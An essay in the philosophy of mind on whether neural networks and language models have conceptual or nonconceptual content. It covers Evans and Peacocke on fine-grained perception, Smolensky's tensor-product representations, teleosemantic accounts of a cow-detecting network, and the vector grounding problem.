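Evans doubted that people have as many colour concepts as there are shades they can tell apart. For example, most people can see the difference between paint chips of two slightly different reds, red27 and red29, when the chips lie side by side. But they have no concept of either shade and judge both chips to be red. Their experiences of the chips differ even though their judgements are the same, so the experiences seem to represent more than their concepts can capture.

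In *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, Christopher Peacocke (2001) extends the argument from which properties people perceive to how they perceive them. He points out that someone can see the same shape as a square or as a diamond. Similarly, a listener can hear middle C and the F sharp above it, played together, as an augmented fourth or as a diminished fifth. The two sound different in context even to a listener who knows no music theory and could not apply either term.

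Peacocke also proposed an exact way to specify such content. For each point in the space around the perceiver, one states whether there is a surface there and, if so, its orientation, hue, brightness and so on. The content of the experience, which Peacocke calls *scenario content*, is the set of all ways of filling the space that fit these values. The experience is correct if the real surroundings are one of them, and the perceiver needs none of the concepts used in the specification. Scenario content does not distinguish seeing a square from seeing a diamond, because both experiences fill the space in the same way. Peacocke therefore adds a second layer of content, which includes the symmetries the perceiver picks up. Someone who sees a square perceives symmetry about lines through the middles of the sides, while someone who sees a diamond perceives symmetry about lines through the corners.

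McDowell replied that people do have concepts as fine as their experiences. Someone looking at the red27 chip can think of its colour as "that shade", and this *demonstrative concept* is exactly as specific as what she sees. Peacocke objected that "that shade" contains the general concept of a shade, and a person could see the colour without having that concept. *Notes to Nonconceptual Mental Content* (Bermúdez and Cahen, 2024) records that McDowell then changed the formula to "coloured thus".

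The new formula does not answer two other objections, one of which concerns memory. McDowell accepts that a genuine concept must remain usable after the chip is gone, at least for a while. But people can tell apart many more shades than they can recognise even a short time later, so they see shades for which they have no concept by McDowell's own test. Some of his allies have responded by weakening or dropping the test.

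The other objection is that someone must already see a shade to think "that shade" and know which one she means, so the concept cannot be what gives the experience its content. Bill Brewer replies that having the experience *is* entertaining a content that includes the concept, so the experience does not come first and make the concept available. This avoids the circularity, but Brewer can no longer explain someone's ability to think of red27 in particular by the fact that red27 is the shade she sees, which seems a good explanation.

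Even if everyone had a demonstrative concept for every shade, McDowell would still have to show that nobody could experience a shade without having the concept. The fact that people can form the concept when they look does not show this. His reply weakens Evans's argument but does not support the view that perception is conceptual.

Some who agree with Evans also think that he and Peacocke rely too much on shades. Kelly (2001), in *The Non-conceptual Content of Perceptual Experience*, accepts Peacocke's conclusion but thinks Peacocke fails to establish it because he emphasises fineness of grain. Kelly argues instead from the example of a partly sunlit wall, which looks the same colour all over even though the sunlit part looks different from the rest. The concept "that colour" picks out the same colour in both places, so it misses the difference. Peacocke replies that a concept of the lighting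 could capture it.

In a later paper, *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, Heck concedes that the argument from shades establishes at most the state view, and suggests a different lesson. A clear sky and a deep sea both look blue, and the beliefs that they are blue share an element. But each always looks some completely determinate shade, and Heck suspects that the two experiences share no element corresponding to "blue". On this suggestion, vision does not group shades together as concepts do.

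A network's activations can take a vast number of slightly different values, but this does not show that they have fine-grained content. The height of the mercury in a thermometer also varies finely, and this does not give the mercury fine-grained content. The argument from shades starts from experiences that everyone in the debate agrees are representational, whereas it is disputed whether a network's activations represent anything.

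### Recombining the parts of a thought

Heck holds that the content view depends on structure. Evans held that thinking that *a* is F draws on two separate abilities, one to think of *a* and one to think of something as being F. It follows that anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G and that *b* is F, a principle called the *generality constraint*. For example, a child who can think that the cat is asleep and that the dog is hungry can also think that the cat is hungry.

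Heck distinguishes a weak form of the constraint, which requires only that a thinker's abilities show this pattern, from a strong form, which also requires that they show it *because* the thinker has separate abilities that combine. A creature could satisfy the weak form alone, but then it would be a mystery why learning to think that the cat is hungry should also enable it to think the same of the dog, the horse and everyone else. For Heck, conceptual content is content that is structured in the strong sense.

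Mental maps show what content without this structure might be like. People seem to find their way around partly by using an internal map. A map of Boston can be wrong, so it has content, but it does not divide into sentences in any particular way. It has no negation, and it cannot represent that either one layout or another is correct. Moving one marker changes its relations to many other places at once, whereas one belief in a list can change while the rest stay the same.

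Heck suggests, as an empirical guess, that vision may resemble a map in this respect. Perhaps people see a small patch of wall as uniform in colour but have to work out, rather than strictly see, that two distant patches are the same colour. If so, "the same colour as" would not combine freely with everything a person can see. Manuel García-Carpintero disagrees in *The Structure of Nonconceptual Content*, arguing that perceptual contents also satisfy a loose enough version of the generality constraint. In that case the constraint would not by itself separate perception from belief.

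Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn (1988) used a closely related idea against neural networks. They observed that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", and called this property of thought *systematicity*. If the mind uses sentence-like representations, they argued, systematicity is easy to explain, because the same symbols for John, Mary and loving occur in both thoughts and the same processes apply to them. If a network's patterns lack such recurring parts, the network leaves systematicity unexplained. If the patterns contain them, the network is only the machinery on which a symbol system runs, and it is the symbol system that explains systematicity.

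The generality constraint is a condition on what counts as conceptual thought, while systematicity is an observation about minds that a theory should explain. The strong form of the constraint connects the two, because it also requires that shared parts explain the pattern. Martin Davies argued that if one concept explains why two beliefs have similar effects, the two belief states must share a causally relevant feature, and that such features amount to a syntax. His *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* concludes that there is at least an apparent tension between connectionism, which models the mind with neural networks, and the ordinary conception of people as thinkers. If a network's patterns had no recurring parts, Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that the network cannot be a model of thought. Evans and Heck could agree, and add that its states might still have nonconceptual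 content.

David Chalmers replied that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument proves too much, because if it worked, it would apply to every neural network, including the brain and any network built to run a symbol system. Others pointed out that a programmer can easily write a symbolic program that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that neither symbolic nor neural architectures guarantee systematicity without further assumptions.

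### Smolensky's coffee and his products

Paul Smolensky denied that a network must either have symbols as parts or have no parts at all. In his informal example, a network represents a cup with coffee by activating units for features such as an upright container, a finger-sized handle, a burnt smell, and hot brown liquid touching porcelain. Subtracting the pattern for an empty cup leaves a pattern for hot brown liquid with a burnt smell and curved sides, touching porcelain, which is coffee as it occurs in a cup. The same subtraction for a can of coffee would leave a pattern for something more like dry granules against metal. The "coffee" patterns resemble one another, but no single pattern needs to appear in all of them.

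This gives the network parts of a sort, but they do not help explain systematicity. In their 1990 reply to Smolensky, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin pointed out that if the coffee pattern changes with its surroundings, having it in one context does not explain the ability to use it in another.

Smolensky's more formal proposal does use parts that stay the same. It assigns one vector to each thing (a *filler*) and another to each position the thing can occupy (a *role*). To bind a filler to a role, one takes their *tensor product*, multiplying every number in the first vector by every number in the second. Let John be (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1), and let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of beloved (1, −1). Binding John to the role of lover gives 1×1, 1×1, 2×1 and 2×1, or (1, 1, 2, 2). The pattern for the whole sentence is the sum of its two bindings:

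| Sentence | Lover binding | Beloved binding | Whole pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | (1, 1, 2, 2) | (3, −3, 1, −1) | (4, −2, 3, 1) |
| Mary loves John | (3, 3, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 2, −2) | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

Adding John's vector to Mary's would give (4, 3) for both sentences and lose the information about who loves whom. The tensor product preserves that information, although no single number in the pattern stands for John. For simplicity, the example builds loving into the roles. Giving the verb its own filler would require a third role, and therefore role vectors of at least three dimensions.

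We can recover the lover from (4, −2, 3, 1) by multiplying each pair of numbers by the lover role and adding the products. The first pair gives 4×1 + (−2)×1 = 2, and the second gives 3×1 + 1×1 = 4. Dividing both by 2, the squared length of the role vector, gives (1, 2), which is John. The same steps with the beloved role give 4 + 2 = 6 and 3 − 1 = 2, and dividing by 2 gives (3, 1), which is Mary. The recovery is exact because the two role vectors are at right angles, so multiplying by one cancels the other's contribution.

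### Whether the parts do any work

Fodor and McLaughlin objected that the vector (1, 2) is not present in the state (4, −2, 3, 1) in the way the word "John" is present on a page. The written word can have effects because it is there. Although a mathematician can calculate the vector, they argued that something that is not present cannot cause anything, and so cannot explain why the network treats related sentences alike.

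One possible reply uses the numbers in the table. Changing the sign of the second and fourth numbers in (4, −2, 3, 1) produces (4, 2, 3, −1), which is the pattern for "Mary loves John". The same change swaps lover and beloved for any two people, whatever their vectors. A network could perform this operation with a single layer of connections, without computing John's vector or Mary's. Chalmers had already argued in 1990 that networks do not need to extract the parts of a representation to process it correctly. A part of a pattern might have effects without being separately present, just as a wind from the south-west pushes a boat north even though no separate northward wind is blowing.

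Fodor and McLaughlin still have a point, because the pattern alone does not favour any one way of dividing it into parts. With (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the roles, the same four numbers break up into the fillers (4, 3) and (−2, 1), neither of which is the filler for John or Mary. Infinitely many other decompositions are possible. The way the rest of the network uses the pattern could favour one decomposition, but that is an empirical matter.

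In 1990 there was little evidence about whether neural networks meet the weak generality constraint, but researchers have since tested trained networks. In one kind of test, they train a network from scratch on an artificial language and hold back certain combinations, so that it can succeed only by recombining what it has learned. Millière discusses an experiment by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2023), who trained a standard network on a stream of small tasks, each with its own rules for turning instructions into outputs. Given a few examples of a new task, the network matched people's accuracy and made similar mistakes, although nobody had built rules of composition into it. This is good evidence for the pattern that the weak generality constraint describes, but little evidence about whether recurring parts produce that pattern.

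Altering a network's internal activations can test whether its parts must be written out separately, like words on a page, to have effects. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Raphaël Millière trained a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, on short programs that set one variable equal to a number or to another variable. To give a variable's value, the network had to follow a chain of up to four assignments and ignore irrelevant chains. By altering its activations, the researchers found that it had learned to use parts of its activation space as a memory with addresses and to move values between them. In this network, at least, the binding of a value to a variable has effects, so parts need not be written out separately to have them.

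A defender of Fodor and McLaughlin can take the other side of the original dilemma and say that the network has learned to run a symbol system. Millière resists this because the regions of activation space that trained networks use for binding do not always behave like separate memory slots. He therefore calls the independence of roles and fillers a matter of degree. The worked example can show what this might mean. If the beloved role were (1, 0), it would no longer be at right angles to the lover role, and "John loves Mary" would be (4, 1, 3, 2). Reading out the lover as before would then give (2.5, 2.5), which is John plus half of Mary. A different readout could still separate them, but in a network that used this one, the identity of the beloved would affect how the lover was processed. Millière argues that calling every such arrangement a language of thought would make the language of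 thought hypothesis trivial.

Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that even when a network is systematic, its architecture does not guarantee that it will be. The 2025 experiment partly supports them, since earlier in training the same network relied on a shallow shortcut that favoured assignments near the beginning of the program. But the objection counts against networks only if something guarantees systematicity in people, and human reasoning is not fully systematic. People, like language models, reason more accurately when a problem's content is familiar and plausible.

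### Networks as vehicles of nonconceptual content

Smolensky tried to show that networks can have the structure Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded, but Adrian Cussins and Ron Chrisley thought networks were interesting partly because they need not have it. In *The connectionist construction of concepts* (1990), Cussins argued that classical cognitive science takes its theory of representation from logic and therefore explains everything in terms of relations among concepts, or between concepts and the senses and muscles. He thought this approach does not suit connectionism, and that explaining networks requires a theory of nonconceptual content.

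Cussins specifies that content through abilities. On his account, an animal perceives its environment in terms of what it can do there. A motorcyclist may know how fast he is going in the sense that he can judge bends and gaps in the traffic, even if he could not give his speed as a number. The standards at this level are success and failure rather than truth and falsity. Concepts come later, as a creature's abilities become less tied to particular situations. Distributed patterns seem a natural vehicle for such content because they can gradually become less dependent on context, as the roles and fillers in trained networks do, whereas a symbol is independent of its context from the start.

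Chrisley argued in 1993 for the same alliance, using a network that learned its way around a simple environment. His *Taking embodiment seriously* (1994) addresses the difficulty of specifying nonconceptual contents, given that the usual method, a "that" clause, expresses a conceptual content. He proposed drawing on what engineers learn from building robots that act in real time and space. One could then specify a content by referring to a system that has it, without translating the content into words.

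These proposals leave open which features of a network's activity carry the content. If every point in activation space were a separate vehicle of content, a network would hardly ever be in the same representational state twice. Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, argues that researchers should say explicitly what kind of thing they take to bear content, and he proposes clusters of points. A new photograph of a cat produces a point the network has never occupied before, but the point falls in an existing cluster, and later layers can process it like the other points there. Clusters also allow comparisons between networks with different numbers of units, which share no individual points.

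Shea's proposal fits less well with the fineness of grain that led Evans to nonconceptual content. A cluster groups similar patterns, as the concept "red" groups red27 with red29. If only clusters are vehicles, then differences *within* a cluster carry no content, however finely the network's states vary. One could respond by looking for smaller clusters inside the large ones, or by allowing a point's position within its cluster to carry content too. Interventions could help decide this for a particular network. There would be little reason to assign content to a point's exact position if moving it within its cluster changed nothing the network did, but some reason if the move changed the output in an orderly way, say by shifting it to a slightly darker red.

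A cluster of cat pictures is also not yet a concept of a cat, at least by Evans's standard, which requires that the network be able to combine the concept with other things it represents. If the network can represent a cat as asleep and a dog as hungry, it must also be able to represent the cat as hungry, and a neat cluster does not show that it can.

### Whether a network without concepts has content

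DINO's lack of concepts would show that its states have no content only if all content were conceptual. The argument from shades and the example of maps are good reasons to reject that premise, and so is the behaviour of animals and infants, if explaining it requires attributing representations to them. But a lack of concepts doesn't show that DINO's states have nonconceptual content, any more than it shows this for a stone. To have nonconceptual content, a state must still have conditions under which it is correct.

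The most developed accounts of such conditions were made for animals that perceive and act, and they fit DINO badly. Peacocke's scenario content locates surfaces relative to the perceiver's body, which DINO lacks, and Cussins's content consists in abilities to act, though DINO never acts. A robot or a game-playing network would be a more promising candidate.

Peacocke originally denied that any creature could have nonconceptual content without also having some concepts. He argued in 1992 that to represent a spatial world, a creature must be able to recognise places it returns to. To do that it must keep track of its own position, which requires at least a primitive concept of itself. Bermúdez replied that a creature can keep track of its position without any such concept, and Peacocke eventually agreed. But both still required the ability to build up a representation of one's surroundings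 and recognise places in it. DINO processes each photograph separately and keeps nothing from one to the next. So even on the view Peacocke came to accept, DINO lacks an ability that genuine spatial content requires, though that ability doesn't depend on having concepts.

DINO's states may have more in common with the early stages of human vision. In David Marr's theory of vision, some states register "zero-crossings", places in a filtered image where the values change sign, which often mark an edge. Hardly anyone who can see has the concept of a zero-crossing, and these states don't depend on what the person believes, but many philosophers and vision scientists attribute content to them. McDowell thinks this is only "as if" content, a convenient way to describe machinery inside an animal, and that it is the animal that really represents things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects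 that his view conflicts with the practice of cognitive scientists and with several philosophical analyses of such states. That practice can be mistaken, but McDowell's view needs more support than the absence of concepts, since his opponents already accept that the person lacks them.

A language model more plausibly satisfies the generality constraint than DINO does, and interventions may eventually show that some models satisfy it in the strong form. That would be evidence that their states have the structure of conceptual thought, but it would not show that the states are about anything. The patterns in Smolensky's scheme recombine perfectly, but (1, 2) stands for John only because it was assigned to him in the example.

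## Content fixed by causes and functions

Philosophers who want to *naturalise* content try to explain how a state could be about something without anyone having assigned it a meaning. They appeal to causes, correlations, biological functions and histories of learning. Coelho Mollo and Millière report in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that most of these philosophers now think content requires both a correlation between the state and what it is about, and a history that explains why the system uses that correlation.

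### A network that detects cows

Suppose engineers train a network to answer whether a photograph shows a cow. They use 2,000 photographs labeled "cow" or "no cow", and almost all the cows are standing on grass. After training, the network answers "cow" whenever it is in state C, which means that its activations fall in a certain region of activation space.

| What the photograph shows | Photographs | Photographs that produce C |
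|---|---|---|
| A cow on grass | 980 | 970 |
| A cow somewhere else | 20 | 5 |
| Grass without a cow | 50 | 30 |
| Neither | 950 | 5 |

Of the 1,010 photographs that produce C, 96.5 per cent show a cow, 99.0 per cent show grass, and 99.5 per cent show a cow or grass. If C were about whatever it correlates with most closely, it would not be about cows. More training could at best make "cow" tie with "cow or grass", because every photograph that shows a cow also shows a cow or grass. Green texture appears in at least as many of these photographs as grass does, because every photograph of grass contains some.

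The same difficulty arises with brains. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, points out that an animal's state may correlate roughly with predators and much more tightly with a shadow pattern on the retina, although "predator" is the more plausible content. The problem is worse in larger networks. Landau and Keren describe a 2026 proof that the number of possible chance correlations between a network's activations and properties of the world grows with the size of the network.

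Now suppose that the engineers show the network a cow on a beach, which does not produce C, and a camel on grass, which does. Whether the network's state is in error depends on the content of C:

| If C is about | Cow on a beach, without C | Camel on grass, with C |
|---|---|---|
| Cows | Error | Error |
| Cows or grass | Error | Correct |
| Green texture | Correct | Correct |

The table counts the absence of C as an error if what C is about is present. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the difficulty of choosing between such contents the *disjunction problem*. If a state is about whatever causes it, then C is about camels on grass, among other things, and can never be wrong.

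Fodor's solution was that mistaken causes depend on correct ones. On his theory, C is about cows if grass would not produce C unless cows did, while cows would produce C even if grass did not. It is unclear whether the network meets this condition. If C had not been correlated with cows, training would not have preserved its response to grass, so the link to grass depends on the link to cows. But in the finished network, most cows produce C through the grass they stand on. If the engineers disabled the response to green texture, the network would miss most cows, so the link to cows also depends on the link to grass. Shea objects that Fodor never explained where the one-way dependence comes from, which leaves the suspicion that we can find the dependence only if we already know the content.

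### What the state is supposed to do

A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise. According to the leading theory of biological functions, pumping is the heart's function because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood, which explains why hearts still exist. A stopped heart still has this function but fails to perform it. Teleosemantics uses functions of this kind to distinguish what a state is supposed to correspond to from what it merely correlates with. Its defenders disagree about where to look for the function.

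Fred Dretske, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), held that a state N is about F only if the probability of F given N was exactly 1 while the system was learning. Errors are then possible only later, in different surroundings. State C fails this test for cows because 35 of the photographs that produced it showed no cow. Without those 35, C would correlate perfectly with cows, but also with "cow or grass". Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, adds that this strict test is unrealistic because real learners make mistakes throughout training.

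Dretske's later theory, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), relies more on function. When a photograph produces C, C triggers the answer "cow". Dretske distinguished this triggering cause from the *structuring cause*, which explains why C leads to that answer. Learning gave C control of the answer because C indicated something, and Dretske held that C is about that thing. It seems to be cows, in which case the beach and camel cases would both be errors. But as Buckner argues, learning from reward depends only on how well a state correlates with reward, and several properties may correlate with reward almost equally well. A network that responded only to grass would have answered correctly for 1,930 of the 2,000 photographs, compared with 1,940 for the trained network. So the fact that C indicated grass explains its role nearly as well as the fact that it indicated cows.

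Ruth Millikan looks instead at the part of the system that uses the state, which she calls its consumer. Honeybees watch another bee's dance and fly to a place that depends on its pattern. In the past, those flights helped the hive when there was nectar at that place, so the dance is about nectar there and is wrong if there is none. In the cow network, the consumer is the part that turns C into an answer. During training, its answer "cow" succeeded only if the photograph's label was "cow", so C is about cows and the network is wrong about both the beach and the camel.

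On this account, a new consumer can give a state new content. If a company connects C to a robotic mower and keeps the connection because it leads the mower to grass, C becomes about grass for the mower. The photograph of the camel would then produce a state that is wrong for one consumer and right for the other.

In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), Karen Neander argues that a simple perceptual state is about what the sensory system that produces it has the function of responding to. The usual example is a frog that snaps at flies and also at small pellets. On Millikan's theory, the frog's state is about food, because snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when it brought them food. Neander's theory implies that the state is about something more like a small, dark, moving thing, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has perceived it correctly. If C mainly responds to green texture, the same reasoning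 suggests that it is about green texture, so C was correct in both cases and the only errors were in the answers.

Shea's theory, *infotel semantics*, considers both how a system produces a state and how it uses that state. Of all the things a state correlates with, its content is the one that explains why evolution or training made the system behave as it does. Different states in a network can therefore have different contents. In the cow network, training may have preserved an early state because it tracked green texture and a later state, C, because it tracked cows. The camel on grass would then produce a correct early state and an incorrect C, and the error would lie in the step between them. This describes the network better than a single label for all its states would. But only 70 of the training photographs showed cows without grass or grass without cows, so deciding which correlation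 explains C still takes some judgement.

DINO's training rewarded matching outputs in the same way whether a picture showed a cat, a fox or a car. A theory that takes functions from training therefore has no obvious reason to say that the state DINO entered in response to the fox was supposed to go with cats, or that it was an error.

Having content in this sense does not require much. Morgan and Piccinini (2017), in *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality*, argue that theories based on information and function apply to too many things unless they also specify what job a representation does inside the system. Morgan and Piccinini think plants have representations even by this stricter standard.

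### Whether training is selection

Natural selection works on a population whose members vary and reproduce. Engineers usually train a single network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each connection weight in the direction that reduces the error. For a connection from a unit directly to the answer, a common version of the rule is:

new weight = old weight − r × (p − y) × a

Here r sets the size of the steps, p is the probability the network gave to "cow", y is 1 if the label is "cow" and 0 otherwise, and a is the unit's activation. Suppose r is 0.1, p is 0.6 and a is 0.9. If the label is "cow", the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.036. If the label is "no cow", the weight falls by 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.054. Over many photographs, the connection becomes strong if the unit tends to be active when the label is "cow".

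The weight has its present value because of how it affected earlier answers, even though this process involves no rival networks or offspring. Theories of function rely on this kind of explanation. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that such theories already allow individual learning to create functions. If reproduction were essential, much of what people learn would have no function either.

A more serious problem is that the rule involves only a label, not an actual cow. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a program called SmartCredit, which learns to rate people's creditworthiness by matching the scores that human assessors gave in millions of old cases. With other training data, the same program might have learned to estimate people's political affiliation or favourite films, so its training plausibly helps to determine what its output is about. But training rewarded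 SmartCredit for agreeing with the assessors. If they consistently underrated nurses, SmartCredit would learn to underrate them too. Its score for a nurse would then correctly predict what an assessor would say but misstate the nurse's creditworthiness.

The problem is clearest when every training photograph shows both a cow and grass or neither. If one team writes 1 for each photograph with a cow, and another team writes 1 for each photograph with grass, their labels for the same photographs will be identical. If the teams also start with the same random weights and use the same training procedure, they will produce identical networks. The calculations alone cannot make one network a cow detector and the other a grass detector.

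A defender of teleosemantics can include the labelling in the networks' history. Cows caused one team's labels and grass caused the other's. But cows and grass were both in view each time, and the causes differ because one team was looking for cows and the other for grass. The difference in content therefore depends on what the teams had in mind. The networks may still have content, but that content looks at least partly derived.

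### Swampman and the chance network

Davidson (1987) imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a man. The duplicate, Swampman, behaves just as the man would, but he has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything. If content depends on history, his thoughts are not about anything at first.

In the network version, a computer fills a file with random digits that happen to match every weight of the trained cow network. For a million weights of sixteen binary digits each, the probability of this is 1 in 2^16,000,000. The chance network gives the same answer as the trained one to every photograph. If training gave C the function of indicating cows, the trained network makes a mistake about the camel, but the chance network doesn't, because none of its states is supposed to do anything. An ordinary copy of the trained file is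 different, since it exists because of what the original learned, as a child's heart exists because of earlier hearts.

Many people find it hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts. Fewer will be bothered by the same conclusion about the chance network, and I doubt this is because its history matters more than Swampman's.

People tend to picture Swampman as conscious, and theories of content do not address consciousness. The verdict that only the trained network has content also has some support. That network succeeds with cows because it learned from photographs of cows, whereas the chance network succeeds by coincidence. But C explains the next answer equally well in both networks, so anyone who uses content to explain present behaviour will find it odd that only one of them has any.

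Landau and Keren explain that Shea accepts that Swampman would have no settled content at first, but holds that he would acquire some by interacting with the world and learning from the results. This account applies less well to the chance network, because its weights do not change in use. Its owners might keep it because it finds cows, which would explain why it still exists, but the owners would be doing all the selecting.

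### Content from future corrections

Buckner bases content on how a system would correct itself, rather than on its past. His theory applies to learners that predict what they will sense next, compare the prediction with what happens and revise their states if the two differ. A state is about the property that these revisions would most probably make it better at indicating, given the learner's environment. This holds even if the learner never finishes revising the state.

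When Buckner's daughter was three, she saw her first tiger and called it a big kitty. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so a theory based on past correlations might imply that her state was about cats or tigers and that she was right. But she would very probably learn to stop applying the state to tigers, so on Buckner's theory it was already about cats, and she was wrong. A frog that keeps snapping at pellets no matter how many it swallows has no content of this sort, though it may have simpler contents that come from evolution or conditioning.

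The theory may seem circular, since it defines content by the correction of errors and an error is a failure to fit the content. Buckner answers with the example of someone who mistakes a plastic duck for a real one, expects quacking and feathers, and notices that they are missing. The learner can detect this mismatch without already knowing what its duck state is about. The expectations have contents of the simpler kind, which the theory needs some other account to explain.

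Buckner and his colleagues tested a similar idea on ravens, which hide food and guard it more carefully if a rival is watching. Sceptics said that the birds might respond only to the direction of a rival's gaze, without representing what the rival sees. The researchers taught ravens to watch through a peephole as a person hid food, and then to steal it. Later, the ravens hid food themselves while the peephole was open and a recording of another raven played behind the wall. They guarded the food as if a rival were watching, although they could see no gaze. Buckner concludes that the ravens' internal state was about seeing all along, because they could connect it with a new cue, but some sceptics disagree.

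The cow network is a poor candidate for having content on this theory. Its weights stop changing when the engineers finish training it, so it can no longer correct its errors. Even during training, someone who already knew the answers corrected it, and Buckner sets such training aside because that person does the correcting that the theory is supposed to explain. A network that learned from videos by predicting the next few seconds would be a better candidate. It might mistake a camel on grass for a cow, predict a moo, and revise its state when the camel did not moo. But if every large animal it met on grass were a cow, no prediction error would lead it to distinguish cows from large animals on grass in general. Buckner accepts that content depends on the environment in this way.

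It is also strange that engineers could remove this sort of content by switching off learning, even if every state and response stayed the same. The theory seems to handle Swampman better, since he would correct his mistakes just as the original man would. But Buckner's definition requires "properly functioning" error correction, and if proper functioning depends on history, Swampman is a problem for this theory as well.

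### Where the first representations come from

Fodor argued that people cannot learn new basic concepts. He thought that learning the concept of a cow would mean testing hypotheses about which things are cows, and that nobody could test such a hypothesis without already being able to represent cows. He concluded that most concepts that single words express are innate.

Shea, in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, uses neural networks to answer Fodor. NETtalk, a 1987 network, learned to turn English text into codes for its pronunciation. Before training, its hidden layer, between input and output, had random connections. The layer's activity carried information about the letters, as almost any effect carries information about its causes, but it represented nothing. After training, the activity fell into two regions, one for vowels and one for consonants, and the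 rest of the network used the difference to choose sounds. On infotel semantics, these regions represent vowels and consonants. The learning process worked on correlations and did not test any hypothesis about vowels, so a new representation developed from states that had no content.

Shea gives a similar account of infants. Half an hour after birth, they tend to look at moving patterns arranged roughly like a face. This gives a separate learning system enough examples to find the regularities that distinguish one face from another, and eventually the child can recognise a particular man, John. The child's visual input carried information about John from the beginning, but at first nothing in the child represented him.

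Wu (2026) argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that teleosemantics and its main rivals cannot explain how a physical system first comes to represent anything. According to Wu, each theory relies at some point on concepts that apply only to a system already organised to represent. For example, Dretske says that during a period of learning, a state acquires the function of indicating something. Wu objects that the learner must already have the right causal and functional organisation for a state to acquire that function.

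Before it learned anything, NETtalk already had an organisation of units, connections and a procedure for changing them. This is a problem for Dretske or Shea only if that organisation must itself involve content. Wu has a better case against NETtalk's output, because the network's designers decided which sounds the output units stood for and used that decision to calculate errors. But if a bacterium swims away from a harmful chemical because of some internal state, natural selection can preserve that arrangement without a designer and without anything having represented the chemical beforehand.

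Wu also sets a higher standard for representation than most teleosemanticists do. The system must use the state in a way that is sensitive to what the state is about, and its own organisation must register when the state is wrong. The cow network does not meet the second condition, since it treats the camel on grass as it would a cow. Teleosemantics may therefore explain how states first come to be correct or incorrect without explaining how a system comes to treat its own states as incorrect. Buckner's predictive learners do register failure, but only because they already have simpler contents to predict with. If selection can explain those simpler contents, the account proceeds in stages and avoids a regress.

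### Networks that have only read text

The cow network receives light patterns that cows helped to produce, but a language model trained only on text receives only words. Stevan Harnad (1990) called this difficulty the *symbol grounding problem* when he described it in earlier programs, which manipulated symbols according to their shapes. He compared such a program to someone who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each string of characters leads only to other strings. Building on Searle's Chinese Room argument, he concluded that the program's symbols have meaning only for the people who interpret them.

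Language models turn words into vectors, which are not arbitrary in the way that symbols are, because words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. The vector for "cow", for example, is closer to the vector for "sheep" than to the vector for "Tuesday". But its nearness to other vectors does not obviously connect it with cows. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the *vector grounding problem*.

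Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) illustrated it with an octopus. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus, which knows no English and has never seen the islands, taps the cable and learns the patterns in the signals. It then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. The argument has roughly these steps:

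1. The octopus has observed only signals and the patterns among them.
2. What a signal means depends on its relation to something else, such as coconuts or a speaker's intentions.
3. Patterns among signals do not establish that relation.
4. So the octopus's messages mean nothing apart from the islanders' interpretation.
5. A model trained only on text is in the octopus's position.
6. So its output means nothing apart from its readers' interpretation.

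Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would fail if an islander asked for something unfamiliar, such as instructions for building a coconut catapult. Language models now often answer such questions plausibly, which counts against the prediction but does not refute the argument, since none of the numbered steps says that the octopus will answer badly. Theories that base content on structure challenge step 3 directly. Coelho Mollo and Millière instead argue that the text came from people who interacted with the world, and that training can give a model more than patterns among signals.

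They begin by separating five things that researchers call *grounding*:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "cow" with |
|---|---|
| Referential | Cows |
| Sensorimotor | Sights, sounds and movements associated with cows, as the system represents them |
| Relational | Other words, such as "milk" and "calf" |
| Communicative | What the other speaker in a conversation means by "cow" |
| Epistemic | Facts about cows in a database |

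Only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other four connect representations with each other and don't explain what connects any of them with the world. (Words such as "and" may be an exception, since their meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow.) Harnad's own solution was sensorimotor, so the same question arises about the sensory states. The cow network, for example, receives pictures, but it is still unclear whether C is about cows. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that giving a model a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding.

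They then argue that language models can have both the correlations and the history that content requires. The correlations are indirect, since cows affect what people write, and what people write affects the model. But most people have never encountered enriched uranium, and they can still think about it because of what they have heard from others. Word order also reflects the world to some extent, for example when a writer describes events in the order they happened.

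It is harder to identify a history that gives a model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world. A model first learns to predict the next word or part of a word in a huge amount of text, and its success depends only on whether its predictions match the text. In the 2025 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on a later stage, in which people compare pairs of answers and developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. If the judges always prefer the more truthful answer, the adjustments will favour internal states that carry information about the world and help the model give true answers. Those states then acquire the function of carrying that information, so they can be about the world and can misrepresent it.

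They also argue, more cautiously, that predicting text may be enough in some limited domains. Suppose a farm's records describe how a cow moves between three fields. The best way to predict which field appears in the next entry may be to keep track of where the cow is. However, the model would receive the same reward if the farm were fictional. The reward directly favours tracking the cow's recorded position, which matches its real position only if the records are accurate.

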